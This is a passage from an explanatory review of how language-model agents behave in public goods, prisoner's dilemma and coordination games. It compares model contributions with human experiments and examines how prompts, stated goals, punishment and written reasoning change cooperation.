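# Cooperation among language-model agents in public goods and coordination games, and whether prosocial prompts generalise

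## What are public goods and coordination games, and how does a language model play one?

Public goods games and coordination games are simplified models of group decisions that economists use to study cooperation. In a public goods game, each player keeps money or pays it into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all players, so paying in helps the group but costs the payer. In a coordination game, players do best by making matching or compatible choices, and more than one such outcome is stable. Researchers have recently had large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play both kinds of game, often with several copies of one model in a group. The interest is partly practical, because companies now run language models as agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, and these agents increasingly have to work with one another.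 Developers can easily change an agent's behaviour by changing its instructions. This makes it appealing to use a prosocial prompt, a text that makes a model take others' interests into account, but raises the question of whether the prompt still works when the setting changes.

### The public goods game

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, set out the standard version. Each of *n* players receives *y* points. Player *i* puts *g*ᵢ of them into a common project and keeps the rest, everyone chooses at the same time, and player *i* earns

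payoffᵢ = *y* − *g*ᵢ + *a* × (sum of all contributions), where *a* < 1 and *n* × *a* > 1.

The number *a* is the marginal per-capita return (MPCR), the amount each player gets back from one point put into the pot. The two conditions on *a* create the dilemma because a point in the pot returns less than a point to the player who contributed it but more than a point to the group as a whole.

Fehr and Gächter used groups of four, with 20 points per player and an MPCR of 0.4. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) gave language models a game with the same numbers. If all four players contribute everything, the pot holds 80 points and each player ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the three end with 0.4 × 60 = 24 each, and the fourth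 ends with 24 + 20 = 44. The fourth player is free-riding, which means contributing little or nothing while sharing in what others contribute.

| Other players who contribute all 20 | Payoff from keeping 20 | Payoff from contributing 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 1 | 28 | 16 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 |
| 3 | 44 | 32 |

In every row, keeping the money earns a player 12 points more than contributing it. Game theorists call an action strictly dominated when some other action earns more whatever the other players do. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to its own public goods game. Contributing any amount is dominated here, because each point contributed loses the player 0.6 points on balance. Universal free-riding is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Yet all four players would be better off if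 everyone contributed, because each would earn 32 points.

In theory, players who care only about money give nothing, even over ten rounds. In the last round, there is no future cooperation to protect, so they have no reason to give. Everyone can foresee this, which removes the reason to give in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. This argument depends on a known last round. Tewolde and colleagues instead let chance decide after each round whether another follows, so the threat of losing future cooperation can make it worth cooperating now.

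The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player relative of this game. Each player either cooperates or defects. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Much of the early evidence on language models comes from the prisoner's dilemma.

### Coordination games

The simplest coordination game is pure matching. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, illustrates it with two drivers who meet head-on and must each pick left or right. Each gets 1 if they pick the same side and 0 otherwise. Both-left and both-right are Nash equilibria, and neither is better than the other. Coordination can also require different choices, as when two drivers meet at a crossroads and one should go while the other stops.

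Battle of the Sexes adds a disagreement about where to meet. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a football match. In a typical version, each gets 2 if they go together to the event they prefer, 1 if they go together to the other event, and 0 if they spend the evening apart. Both joint outings are Nash equilibria, but the players prefer different ones. If each defers to the other's taste, they go to different events and both get 0.

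In the stag hunt, the players agree on which outcome is best. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all work together, while any of them can catch a rabbit alone. Crawford's small version has two effort levels, 1 and 2, and pays each player twice the lowest effort in the group minus the player's own effort. Each player gets 2 if both choose 2, and 1 if both choose 1. A player who chooses 2 while the partner chooses 1 gets nothing. High effort is therefore worth the risk only if a player thinks the partner is at least 50% likely to choose it too. With other payoffs, a player needs more confidence. Devetag and Ortmann's *When and Why?* gives an example from the experimental literature in which joint effort pays 1,000, failed effort pays 0 and the safe choice pays 800, so the break-even probability is 80%.

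The weakest-link game, also called the minimum-effort game, extends the stag hunt to more players and more levels of effort. Its payoff is

payoffᵢ = 2 × (lowest effort in the group) − (own effort).

Efforts range from 1 to 7. If everyone chooses 7, each player earns 7, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns 1. A player who chooses 7 when the lowest effort is 1 loses 5. Every common effort level is a Nash equilibrium, because no player gains by changing effort alone. A player who drops one step below the others saves 1 but loses 2, and a player who climbs one step above them loses 1, because the lowest effort does not change. Everyone prefers the equilibrium at 7, which is also a Pareto optimum, meaning nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

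Group size matters even though the formula contains no *n*. In the version with two effort levels, if each of the other players independently chooses high effort with the same probability, 50% is enough to make high effort worthwhile in a pair. In a group of fifteen, the probability has to be about 95% for each player, because all fourteen others must choose high effort.

Coordination games go wrong for a different reason than the public goods game does. Crawford points out that they have no incentive problem in the usual sense, since the best outcome is itself an equilibrium. The obstacle is strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what the others will do. In the stag hunt, a player who knew for certain that everyone else would do their part would join in. In the public goods game, a player with the same knowledge would still have an incentive to free-ride, which would earn 44 points.

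Prosocial prompts appeal to concern for others, which is a stronger remedy in the public goods game than in the stag hunt. In the four-player game above, a player who contributes a point loses 0.6 points on balance, and the other three gain 1.2 between them. A player who values another's point at more than half of one of their own will therefore contribute, whatever they expect the rest to do. In the two-player stag hunt, a player who cares about the partner's payoff exactly as much as their own still needs 25% confidence that the partner will choose high effort, compared with 50% for a player who cares only about their own payoff. If they have no confidence in the partner, they do best to choose low effort, since extra effort would help nobody.

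Some public goods games also have features of coordination games. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, include a threshold public goods game in which the group earns nothing unless its contributions pass a set total. Players are still tempted to free-ride, but their best choice also depends on what they expect others to contribute. Punishment can also turn a social dilemma into a coordination game, as Li, Cong and Wang (2018) note in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of minimum-effort coordination games*. Once enough players contribute and punish those who do not, even a selfish player does better by contributing.

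### What people do in these games

At first, people rarely play a public goods game the way the dominance argument predicts. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve experiments in which average contributions in the first rounds were between 40 and 60 percent of the endowment. By the final round, 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing. Researchers who compare language models with people usually have this decline from about half the endowment in mind.

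The decline can happen without people becoming selfish as they learn. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked participants how much they would contribute for different contributions by the others. Half were conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, and about a third were free-riders. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, traced the decline to imperfect conditional cooperation, in which many people want to contribute, but somewhat less than the others do. For example, if everyone starts at 10 points and then gives 80 percent of the previous round's average, contributions fall to about 1.3 points by the tenth round, even though nobody's attitude has changed.

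Fehr and Gächter's experiment added a second stage to each round, in which players saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. In groups that stayed together for ten rounds, the average contribution was 7.5 points without punishment and 17.0 with it. The gap was wider in the last round, when the averages were 3.2 and 18.2. Punishment also worked among near-strangers, raising the average from 3.7 points to 11.5 when the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round. That result is harder to explain by selfishness, because a person who punishes a stranger pays for a benefit that will go to somebody else.

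Higher contributions do not always leave a group richer, because when players punish each other, both the punisher and the punished lose money. *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2026) varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. Depending on the condition, the effect of allowing punishment ranged from a 43 percent gain in the group's welfare to a 44 percent loss. A study of people or models that reports only contributions can therefore miss whether the group ended up better off.

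The classic evidence on coordination comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). As Crawford describes the experiments, groups of 14 to 16 students played a weakest-link game with efforts from 1 to 7 and payoffs equivalent to the formula above. After each round they learned only the group's lowest effort. Their first choices were widely scattered, but within ten rounds 72 percent had reached the lowest effort. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, 96 percent reached the highest level by the fifth round, so the students had not misread the payoff table. The payoffs alone did not cause the decline either, because under the original payoffs 90 percent of players in fixed pairs climbed to the highest effort within seven rounds. Players whose partner changed every round showed no clear trend.

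Devetag and Ortmann warn against reading too much into the large-group result. Other laboratories have replicated it many times, but Devetag and Ortmann's survey also covers experiments in which groups did better because the best outcome paid more, effort cost less or players had more rounds to explore. In one stag hunt study, two-way communication eliminated coordination failure. They conclude that such failure is probably the exception. There is therefore no single human benchmark for coordination, and a fair comparison with models has to match the group size, the payoffs and what players learn after each round.

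### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text and produces text, so the experimenter has to turn the game into text. An ordinary computer program runs the game. It sends each agent a prompt, extracts the decision from the reply, waits until all the replies are in, calculates the payoffs, and writes the results into the prompts for the next round. The model retains nothing between rounds, so its only record of earlier rounds is the history the program includes in the prompt.

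Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the full prompts for *Corrupted by Reasoning*, and these follow the usual pattern. Seven agents play 15 rounds. Each round's prompt identifies the game as a public goods game and gives the round number, the rules, the payoff formula and the agent's total earnings so far. It also includes the agent's own record for up to five past rounds, with the reasons it gave at the time, and an anonymous record of the other agents. The program shuffles the other agents' labels every round so that no agent can build up a reputation. The agent must then state how many points it will contribute, replying in JSON, a text format that a program can read, with one field for its reasoning and one for the number.

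Most game prompts combine rules, history, a stated objective, a persona and a reply format, but the mix varies widely between studies. The public goods prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) has no history or persona. Its rules are that there are three other players, that the model has $20, and that it will earn what it keeps plus half of everything contributed (an MPCR of 0.5). The model must reply with a single whole number. Ilami and Heydari studied history itself. Their agents normally see only their own past and a summary of the group's last result, and the experimenters choose which agents can also see which others' past moves.

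The reply format can affect the decision. If a model has to write its reasons first, it produces its number with those reasons in its context, whereas a model that may output only an integer has no such text to build on.

Experimenters need to take the most care with the objective. Human participants in a laboratory play for money, and Fehr and Gächter's took home $34 on average. A model isn't paid, and its points are only text, so the experimenter must either state a goal or leave the model to infer one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left the goal out, while the game rules in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) end with an instruction to maximise the final payout. Such an instruction can decide the result. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) reports that, in a game adapted from Fehr and Gächter's, an instruction to maximise final earnings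 left contributions near zero.

A low contribution can therefore mean two different things. If the prompt tells a model to maximise its own payout, free-riding in a public goods game correctly follows that instruction, but if the prompt gives no goal, free-riding is evidence about the model's default behaviour. Even a prompt with no stated goal is not quite neutral. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues name the game in their prompt and, when an agent chooses which group to join, ask it to reason about the best strategy. A model trained on the economics literature may recognise the experiment and reproduce the textbook answer. Bin Tareaf checks for this by asking models, outside the game, whether they can name the experiment from its instructions, and by adding a condition in which the prompt names it.

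An experimenter can put a prosocial prompt in several places, including the persona, a short description of who the agent is supposed to be. The objective can refer to the group's earnings instead of the agent's own, and the rules can describe a choice in moral terms.

### What "generalise" can mean

Suppose a prosocial prompt raises contributions in one of these games. The behaviour transfers if it persists when the wording, payoffs, partners, group size or game changes, or when the agents move from a game to real work. Transfer across one of these changes does not imply transfer across another.

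New wording is the mildest change. Bin Tareaf separates edits of form, which present the same information differently (such as listing two actions in the opposite order or laying out a persona as a table), from edits of content, which add or alter information (such as a moral framing or a self-interested persona). Across several games, edits of form shifted behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, and edits of content did so in 56 of 111. Sensitivity to form is a fault, whereas sensitivity to content is defensible because the model has learned something new about the situation.

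A player's best choice can change when the payoffs do. Bin Tareaf includes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation is the selfishly best choice, to test whether models follow the incentives or a remembered script. Prosocial prompts can be tested with the opposite change, in which contributing reduces the group's total. If the MPCR in a four-player game falls to 0.2, each point contributed returns only 0.8 points to the group, so a player who cares about the group should keep their points. If a prosocial prompt still produced full contributions, it would have taught the model to give rather than to weigh others' interests.

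What counts as helping depends on the game. In a public goods game, a generous player contributes to the shared pot. In the stag hunt, it takes the risk of relying on the others, and in Battle of the Sexes it may settle on one outing and stick to it. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, therefore tested each of 41 models on six games and recorded a profile instead of a single cooperation score. Even games with the same name can differ. In the study's public goods game, each agent divides its endowment between itself, its own group's pot and a second pot shared by two groups, so contributions are not directly comparable with those in the four-player game.

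An agent's partners can change while the rules of the game stay fixed. An agent that cooperates with copies of itself may meet a different model, a determined free-rider, or a new partner every round. Tewolde and colleagues found that repeated play sustains cooperation between fixed partners, but that this cooperation deteriorates sharply when the partners vary.

When testing the effect of group size, many experimenters fix the multiplier on the pot instead of the marginal per capita return (MPCR). The MPCR is then the multiplier divided by the number of players. With a multiplier of 1.6, it is 0.4 in a group of four but only 0.2 in a group of eight, so a player loses more on each point contributed as the group grows. If the experimenter holds the MPCR at 0.4 instead, that loss stays the same, but the group's total return on each point grows with its size, reaching 20 points in a group of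 50. If contributions drop in larger groups under a fixed multiplier, the cause may therefore be the weaker incentive rather than group size itself.

In real tasks, unlike in games, the agent isn't given a payoff table. Kumar and colleagues had teams of agents analyse data and write scientific reports while drawing on a shared budget. An agent in that position has to notice that its spending leaves less for the others before any disposition to cooperate can affect its behaviour.

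## How much do models contribute when nobody tells them to cooperate?

Most of the small language models tested start a public goods game by contributing about half of their money, much as people do. People then contribute less and less, but these models usually keep their contributions steady or raise them. The most detailed evidence comes from SILICA, a set of test games that Bin Tareaf ran on twelve open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are published for anyone to run), all small enough to fit on one consumer graphics card.

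### From the first round to the last

Bin Tareaf had each model play ten rounds of Fehr and Gächter's four-player, 20-point game against copies of itself, normally in 30 separate runs. Bin Tareaf then compared the models' contributions with human averages of 50 percent of the endowment in the first round and 15 percent in the last. A model counted as matching people only if the 90 percent confidence interval for its difference from the human average stayed within 10 percentage points, a margin published before the first run. One model completed too few runs to count. Of the other eleven, eight matched the human level in the first round and none did in the last.

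| Model (size in billions of parameters) | First round, % of endowment | Last round, % of endowment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (32) | 15 | 0 |
| Qwen3 (14) | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen3 (8) | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 57 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 40 | 48 |
| Qwen1.5 (7) | 50 | 89 |
| Gemma 2 (9) | 50 | 99 |
| Phi-3 mini | 53 | 79 |
| Mistral (7) | 54 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 55 | 97 |
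| Human average | 50 | 15 |

Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, and three showed no change. Only the largest Qwen3 model's contributions fell, and they started low. Contributions can fall in this game. When Bin Tareaf ran simple programmed conditional cooperators in it, their contributions dropped from 48 percent to 7 percent.

The first-round match with the human average may be weak evidence that models play like people. Ten points is the midpoint of the allowed range, so a model that picks a middle number will match the average anyway. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model contributed exactly half in the first and last rounds of every run. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested, generated the phrase "moderate initial strategy" to explain an opening contribution of 10 tokens. Human groups reach the same average with some people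 giving nothing and others giving everything.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, therefore compared whole distributions of contributions. Teo had six Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, play a game with the same numbers as SILICA's, and compared their contributions with those of 96 people in St. Gallen. Teo measured the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The average distance was between 0.40 and 0.52 at every model size. A distance of 0.4 means that, for some amount, the share of players who contribute that much or less differs by 40 percentage points between models and people.

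The people in St. Gallen reduced their contributions by 0.91 tokens a round, while models of every size increased theirs, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round on average. The models' contributions fell in only a few settings, all of which involved the 3-billion-parameter model and a competitive prompt.

Training may incline models to cooperate even when nobody tells them to. Teo compared base models, which have only learned to continue a text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions made larger opening contributions, and this difference was bigger than the effect of size, randomness or prompt framing. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, however, because the base models also received a different prompt format, which broke off mid-sentence for them to complete.

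### Why contributions do not decline

People's contributions fall largely because many of them want to give somewhat less than others do. Models might avoid this decline by giving the same amount regardless of what others give. To test this, Teo told each of three models that the other three players would each contribute a certain amount, varied that amount from 0 to 20 tokens, and measured how the model's own contribution changed. For each extra token from the others, the 1.5-billion-parameter model added 0.12 to 0.23 tokens, depending on how much randomness Teo allowed in its output. The 7-billion model added 0.25 to 0.34. The 32-billion model added 0.47 to 0.70, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of human conditional cooperators.

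The largest model thus responded to others about as strongly as people do, yet its contributions did not decay in repeated play. Teo concludes that the models pick a level of play that fits the type of game and keep to it, without revising their beliefs between rounds. The term "level" comes from level-k theory, which ranks players by how many steps they take in reasoning about what others will do. The standard test is a game in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player guesses without a strategy, at 50 on average. A level-1 player expects that and picks 33, and a level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and picks 22. People's guesses spread across these values, while each of Teo's models concentrated on one or two.

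Level-k theory fits the guessing game better than the public goods game. In the public goods game, contributing is strictly dominated, so a self-interested player at level 1 or higher gives nothing. A steady contribution of 8 or 12 tokens does not match any level unless the player also cares about the others.

Flat contributions are also weaker evidence of static play than they look. Suppose each player gives 3.2 tokens plus 0.6 tokens for every token in the others' average contribution. Once everyone contributes 8 tokens, nobody changes, because 3.2 + 0.6 × 8 = 8. These players respond to one another every round, but their contributions now look the same as those of players who ignore everyone and give 8 tokens each round. The 32-billion-parameter model also contributed 8 tokens in the last round under neutral instructions. Teo reports how steeply the model's contribution changed with the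 others' contributions, but not the fixed part, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

Teo's test of how models respond to the end of the game is more persuasive. The 32-billion-parameter instruction-trained model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave each round an 80 percent chance of leading to another than when it announced ten rounds. This is sensible, but when Teo added the sentence "This is the final round", the model still contributed its usual amount at all but one randomness setting. Its higher contributions in open-ended games appear to come from associating such games with cooperation, rather than from reasoning about what a last round implies. Smaller models and base models did not even contribute differently in open-ended and fixed-length games.

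Perhaps the models simply continue whatever pattern they find in the record of past rounds. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, investigated this with GPT-5, a larger commercial model from OpenAI, and repeated the experiment with Qwen3-Plus. In each round, 50 agents saw the cost of joining a project and decided whether to join. An agent who joined earned

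payoff = private value + β × (number who join) − cost,

and an agent who stayed out earned 0. Liu and colleagues call this a public goods game, but nobody can free-ride in it, because those who stay out get nothing from the project. The difficulty is to predict how many others will join, which matters more when β is larger.

If all the agents are fully rational, the number who join depends only on the current cost. Liu and colleagues therefore presented the same six costs in different orders and let the agents see none, three or six of the past rounds. They measured error as the root-mean-square gap between the number who joined and the number theory predicts. With β at 0.25 and steadily rising costs, three rounds of history cut GPT-5's error from 6.2 agents to 0.8. When the costs alternated between high and low, moving towards the middle, the error was 15.9 without history and 7.3 with it.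 With β at 0.75, the same alternating order gave errors of 18.7 without history and 14.2 with it. Liu and colleagues infer that the agents were extending trends rather than reasoning about one another.

Liu and colleagues' own figures weaken this conclusion. In a second jumping order, which started in the middle and moved outwards, three rounds of history cut the error from 17.2 to 3.3 with β at 0.25, although there was no steady trend to extend. The error also varied from 6.2 to 17.2 between orders when the agents supposedly saw no history. If they saw only the current cost, the order should have made little difference. One possible reason is that, in the procedure the paper describes, the program typically announces the previous round's turnout along with the new cost.

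A further, theoretical objection is that past turnout is irrelevant only if every agent plays the equilibrium. An agent whose partners make mistakes should use the record to predict how many of them will join, which is a form of reasoning about others. The experiment does show that GPT-5's accuracy depends on the order of events, which would not happen if it used only equilibrium reasoning. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Teo varied the record in an ordinary public goods game, so it remains untested whether copying past rounds keeps contributions flat there.

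### When agents can punish one another

Punishment sharply raised contributions in Fehr and Gächter's experiment with people, but it never raised them significantly in SILICA. After each round, SILICA's agents could pay 1 point to take 3 points from another player, spending up to 10 points on each target. Allowing punishment significantly lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, by as much as 53 percent of the endowment. In the median model, at least one agent paid to punish another in 97 percent of runs. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. Two Qwen3 models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

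The lack of any increase is partly a ceiling effect. Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and two of the Qwen3 models already contributed almost everything without punishment, so they had little room to contribute more. But a ceiling effect cannot explain the declines or the results of Teo's experiment, in which models playing without punishment contributed between 8.0 and 15.6 of their 20 tokens in the last round. Adding punishment lowered last-round contributions at all six sizes, by between 0.3 and 2.3 tokens. In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised contributions by about 12 tokens.

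One reason may be that Teo's 1.5-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models punished players more when they contributed more, which makes contributing less attractive. Some human groups do this too, often in revenge for earlier punishment, but Teo found almost no link between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. Punishing high contributors cannot be the whole explanation, because the 32-billion-parameter model mainly punished low contributors and its contributions still fell from 8.0 tokens to 7.5.

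Teo also tried calling the punishment a "deduction", a "fee" or "points". None of these names consistently raised or lowered contributions across model sizes. Teo treats the findings about targets as provisional, since they changed with the wording and model size, and the software recorded unreadable replies as decisions not to punish.

### Can models still predict how people respond?

In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) come to a more favourable conclusion than Bin Tareaf and Teo. Sreedhar's team asked whether groups of models respond to changes in a public goods game in the same direction as people. Their agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had names, memories and plans. The agents took turns leaving a shared game room to tell a moderator privately how much they would contribute. Most of the games lasted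 one round.

Changes to the game moved the agents' contributions in the same direction as people's. People contribute about 60 percent of their endowment when the experimenter calls the game the "Teamwork Game" and 40 percent when it is the "Taxation Game". The agents contributed more than 60 percent under the first name and less than 40 percent under the second. Making contributions public raises them by 6 percentage points among people and raised them by 25 points among the agents, from about 35 percent to 60. Agents with $80 contributed a smaller share when the other players had $20 and $50 than when everyone had $80, as people do.

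These results are compatible with SILICA because they concern differences between conditions. A model can respond to a change in the game in the same direction as people do and still contribute a different amount or follow a different path over time. In Sreedhar and colleagues' one five-round experiment, agents given the name "Teamwork Game" went from 75 percent to 55, and those given "Taxation Game" went from 30 percent to 45. The average of the two groups barely changed, from 52.5 percent to 50, so the decline seen in people was largely missing here too.

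Sreedhar and colleagues interpret the convergence as the name's effect wearing off, as an experiment with people in a different game would suggest. But each group contained two agents that were told one name and two that were told the other, so the agents may instead have adjusted to one another.

The two studies also interpret similar behaviour differently. A game's title is part of its content, and in SILICA changing the content altered behaviour in about half of the comparisons. Bin Tareaf treats this as a reason to doubt that findings are robust, while Sreedhar and colleagues treat a response to the title as a successful replication. Which interpretation is fairer depends on whether people respond as strongly, and making contributions public had a 25-point effect, about four times the effect in people. Some of the difference may come from the design, because the agents decided in a fixed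 order and, in the public version, later agents could learn what earlier ones had given before deciding.

A model might also reproduce a published result because its training data described it. To address this, Sreedhar and colleagues borrowed a manipulation that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried in a public goods game. Before the game, they gave some agents sentences such as "caring for each other" and others sentences such as "I want to profit". The first group contributed about 65 percent and the second about 30. This makes recall of a particular experiment less likely, but the sentences come close to telling the agents what to do. A model could pass the test by following the hint, even if it doesn't capture how such sentences affect people.

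Sreedhar and colleagues have shown that a simulation can sometimes predict the direction in which a change will shift people's behaviour. They ran only five or ten games per condition with a single model, so they have not shown that it can predict the size of the shift.

### Sensitivity to wording and the choice of model

In SILICA, prompt changes that kept the same information rarely affected behaviour, but a few had very large effects. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma prompt, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points from 85 percent, and Llama 3.1's fell by 40 points. In the public goods game, presenting the persona as a table instead of a sentence raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's contributions by 21 percent of the endowment.

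Newer models also respond to changes of this sort. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, in a four-player threshold game. Each player could contribute up to 30 tokens, and the group needed 60 in total. The prompt showed a contribution already filled in, followed by one of four sentences explaining that the player could change it. Models were more likely to choose a number when it was filled in than when it was not, but the effect was weaker when the sentence included "select whatever number you prefer". The same model could follow the suggestion closely under one wording and almost ignore it under another. The researchers turned off extended reasoning in the GPT models, so the results for those models describe their immediate answers.

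The choice of model can matter more than the wording. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rate of cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Differences between developers explained more of this variation than model size or reasoning ability did. Models from the same developer also differed. GPT-4o Mini, the model that Sreedhar and colleagues used, cooperated 50.3 percent of the time, while its successor, GPT-5 Mini, cooperated 6.3 percent of the time. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent over four generations.

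Unlike Teo's models, some of these larger models also cooperate less at the end of the game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. These rates come from the two-player prisoner's dilemma, so they do not carry over to groups, but they are a strong reason not to treat SILICA's small models as typical of commercial ones. SILICA also provides almost no evidence on reasoning models, because the only one it includes completed a single run of the public goods game.

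Even studies of recent commercial models disagree. Tewolde and colleagues found near-universal defection in social dilemmas when nothing in the rules supported cooperation. Their games, partners and prompts all differ from Affonso's, so it is hard to tell what causes the disagreement.

### The goal in the prompt

Another problem with much of the literature is that different studies give the models different goals, and some prompts give none. Teo's neutral version asks the agent to decide "how many of your 20 tokens to place in the shared pot". *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) uses the phrase "would you like to contribute" when asking the model how much of $20 to give, which presents the choice as a matter of preference. Ilami and Heydari also leave the goal open, but their prompt includes the line "the group earns more when contributions are high".

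Other prompts, such as the one in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tell the model to be selfish. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a prompt for two agents describes them as "independently trying to maximize your own total points". *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) uses both a neutral prompt and one that begins "Prioritize collective welfare."

| Study and version | Goal or hint in the prompt | Players | MPCR |
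|---|---|---|---|
| Teo, neutral | None | 4 | 0.4 |
| *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* | None | 4 | 0.5 |
| *The AI in the Mirror*, neutral | None | 2 | 0.8 |
| Ilami and Heydari | No goal, but a hint that high contributions help the group | 10 | 0.5 |
| Teo, competitive | "aiming to maximise your own earnings" | 4 | 0.4 |
| *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* | "maximize your final payout" | varies | 1.5 ÷ players |
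| *The AI in the Mirror*, collective | "Prioritize collective welfare" | 2 | 0.8 |

In a single round, contributing 30 percent of the endowment is too much for a model told to maximise its own payout and too little for one told to put collective welfare first. If the prompt gives no goal, there is no correct amount. An average across the three kinds of prompt would therefore have no clear meaning. In repeated games, even the selfish benchmark is less clear, because contributing early may increase a model's own payout later.

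The effect of the stated goal depends on the model, so researchers can't apply a standard correction for it. Teo's competitive prompt had no significant effect on average, although it contains an instruction similar to the one that nearly eliminated contributions in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*. Teo's prompt raised opening contributions in the smaller models and lowered them in the larger ones, perhaps because only the larger ones could follow it. The average also includes base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. The prompt changed more than the goal, since it called the other players "rivals".

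The games differ in other ways that affect the numbers. Players lose less by contributing in *The AI in the Mirror*, where the MPCR is 0.8, so higher contributions there would not by themselves show that the model is more generous. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) lets players only contribute or keep, so its contribution rate measures how often players contribute, whereas Teo's measures how much they contribute.

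The same model can produce conflicting results in games with the same payoffs. Bin Tareaf and Teo both tested Qwen2.5 at 7 and 14 billion parameters. In Bin Tareaf's SILICA, the smaller model was contributing 48 percent of its endowment by the end and the larger 79 percent. The order reversed in Teo's neutral condition, where the smaller model ended at 78 percent and the larger at 62 percent. The two studies differ in their prompts, reply formats and randomness settings, and Bin Tareaf describes the baseline prompt as neutral without printing it. A contribution rate is therefore most informative when compared with another from the same experiment, with the same model and payoffs and only the goal changed. The neutral and collective prompts in *The AI in the Mirror* come close to allowing this comparison.

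## Do longer reasoning and longer memory make models free-ride?

Written reasoning made several models released in 2024 and early 2025 much less willing to contribute, but it hardly changed others. Among newer models, more reasoning does not consistently mean more free-riding. The question arises because many leading models are now reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) takes its title from a study in which people who decided quickly in a public goods game contributed more than those who took longer. Later experiments with people have given mixed results.

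### Making one model think longer

Li and Shirado first tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, in a single round of a public goods game. Each of the four players had 100 points and contributed all or none of them. The MPCR was 0.5, so contributing lowered a player's own payoff by 50 points.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. The rate fell by about 60 percent when the prompt required five or six written reasoning steps first, and it was 33 percent with fifteen steps, so most of the fall came with the first five or six steps. When the researchers instead showed GPT-4o its first answer and told it to "consider the outcomes and respond again", the contribution rate fell by 57.7 percent.

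Because the model and the payoffs stayed the same, writing out reasons must have changed the decision. Li and Shirado counted the reasoning steps but did not judge their quality, so the result does not show that GPT-4o reasoned well. A request to reconsider may also imply that the first answer was wrong. Contributing was always "Option A", so some of the apparent generosity in the quick answers could be a habit of picking the first option. Li and Shirado acknowledge that they should have varied the order.

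### Switching reasoning on and off

Li and Shirado next compared five pairs of models with and without reasoning, again in 100 trials each. Their games included the dictator game, in which a player divides 100 points with a partner who has none and cannot refuse.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Public goods, % contributing | Prisoner's dilemma, % cooperating | Dictator game, % given away |
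|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 | 50 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash-Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 | 47 → 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 49 → 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 | 41 → 32 |
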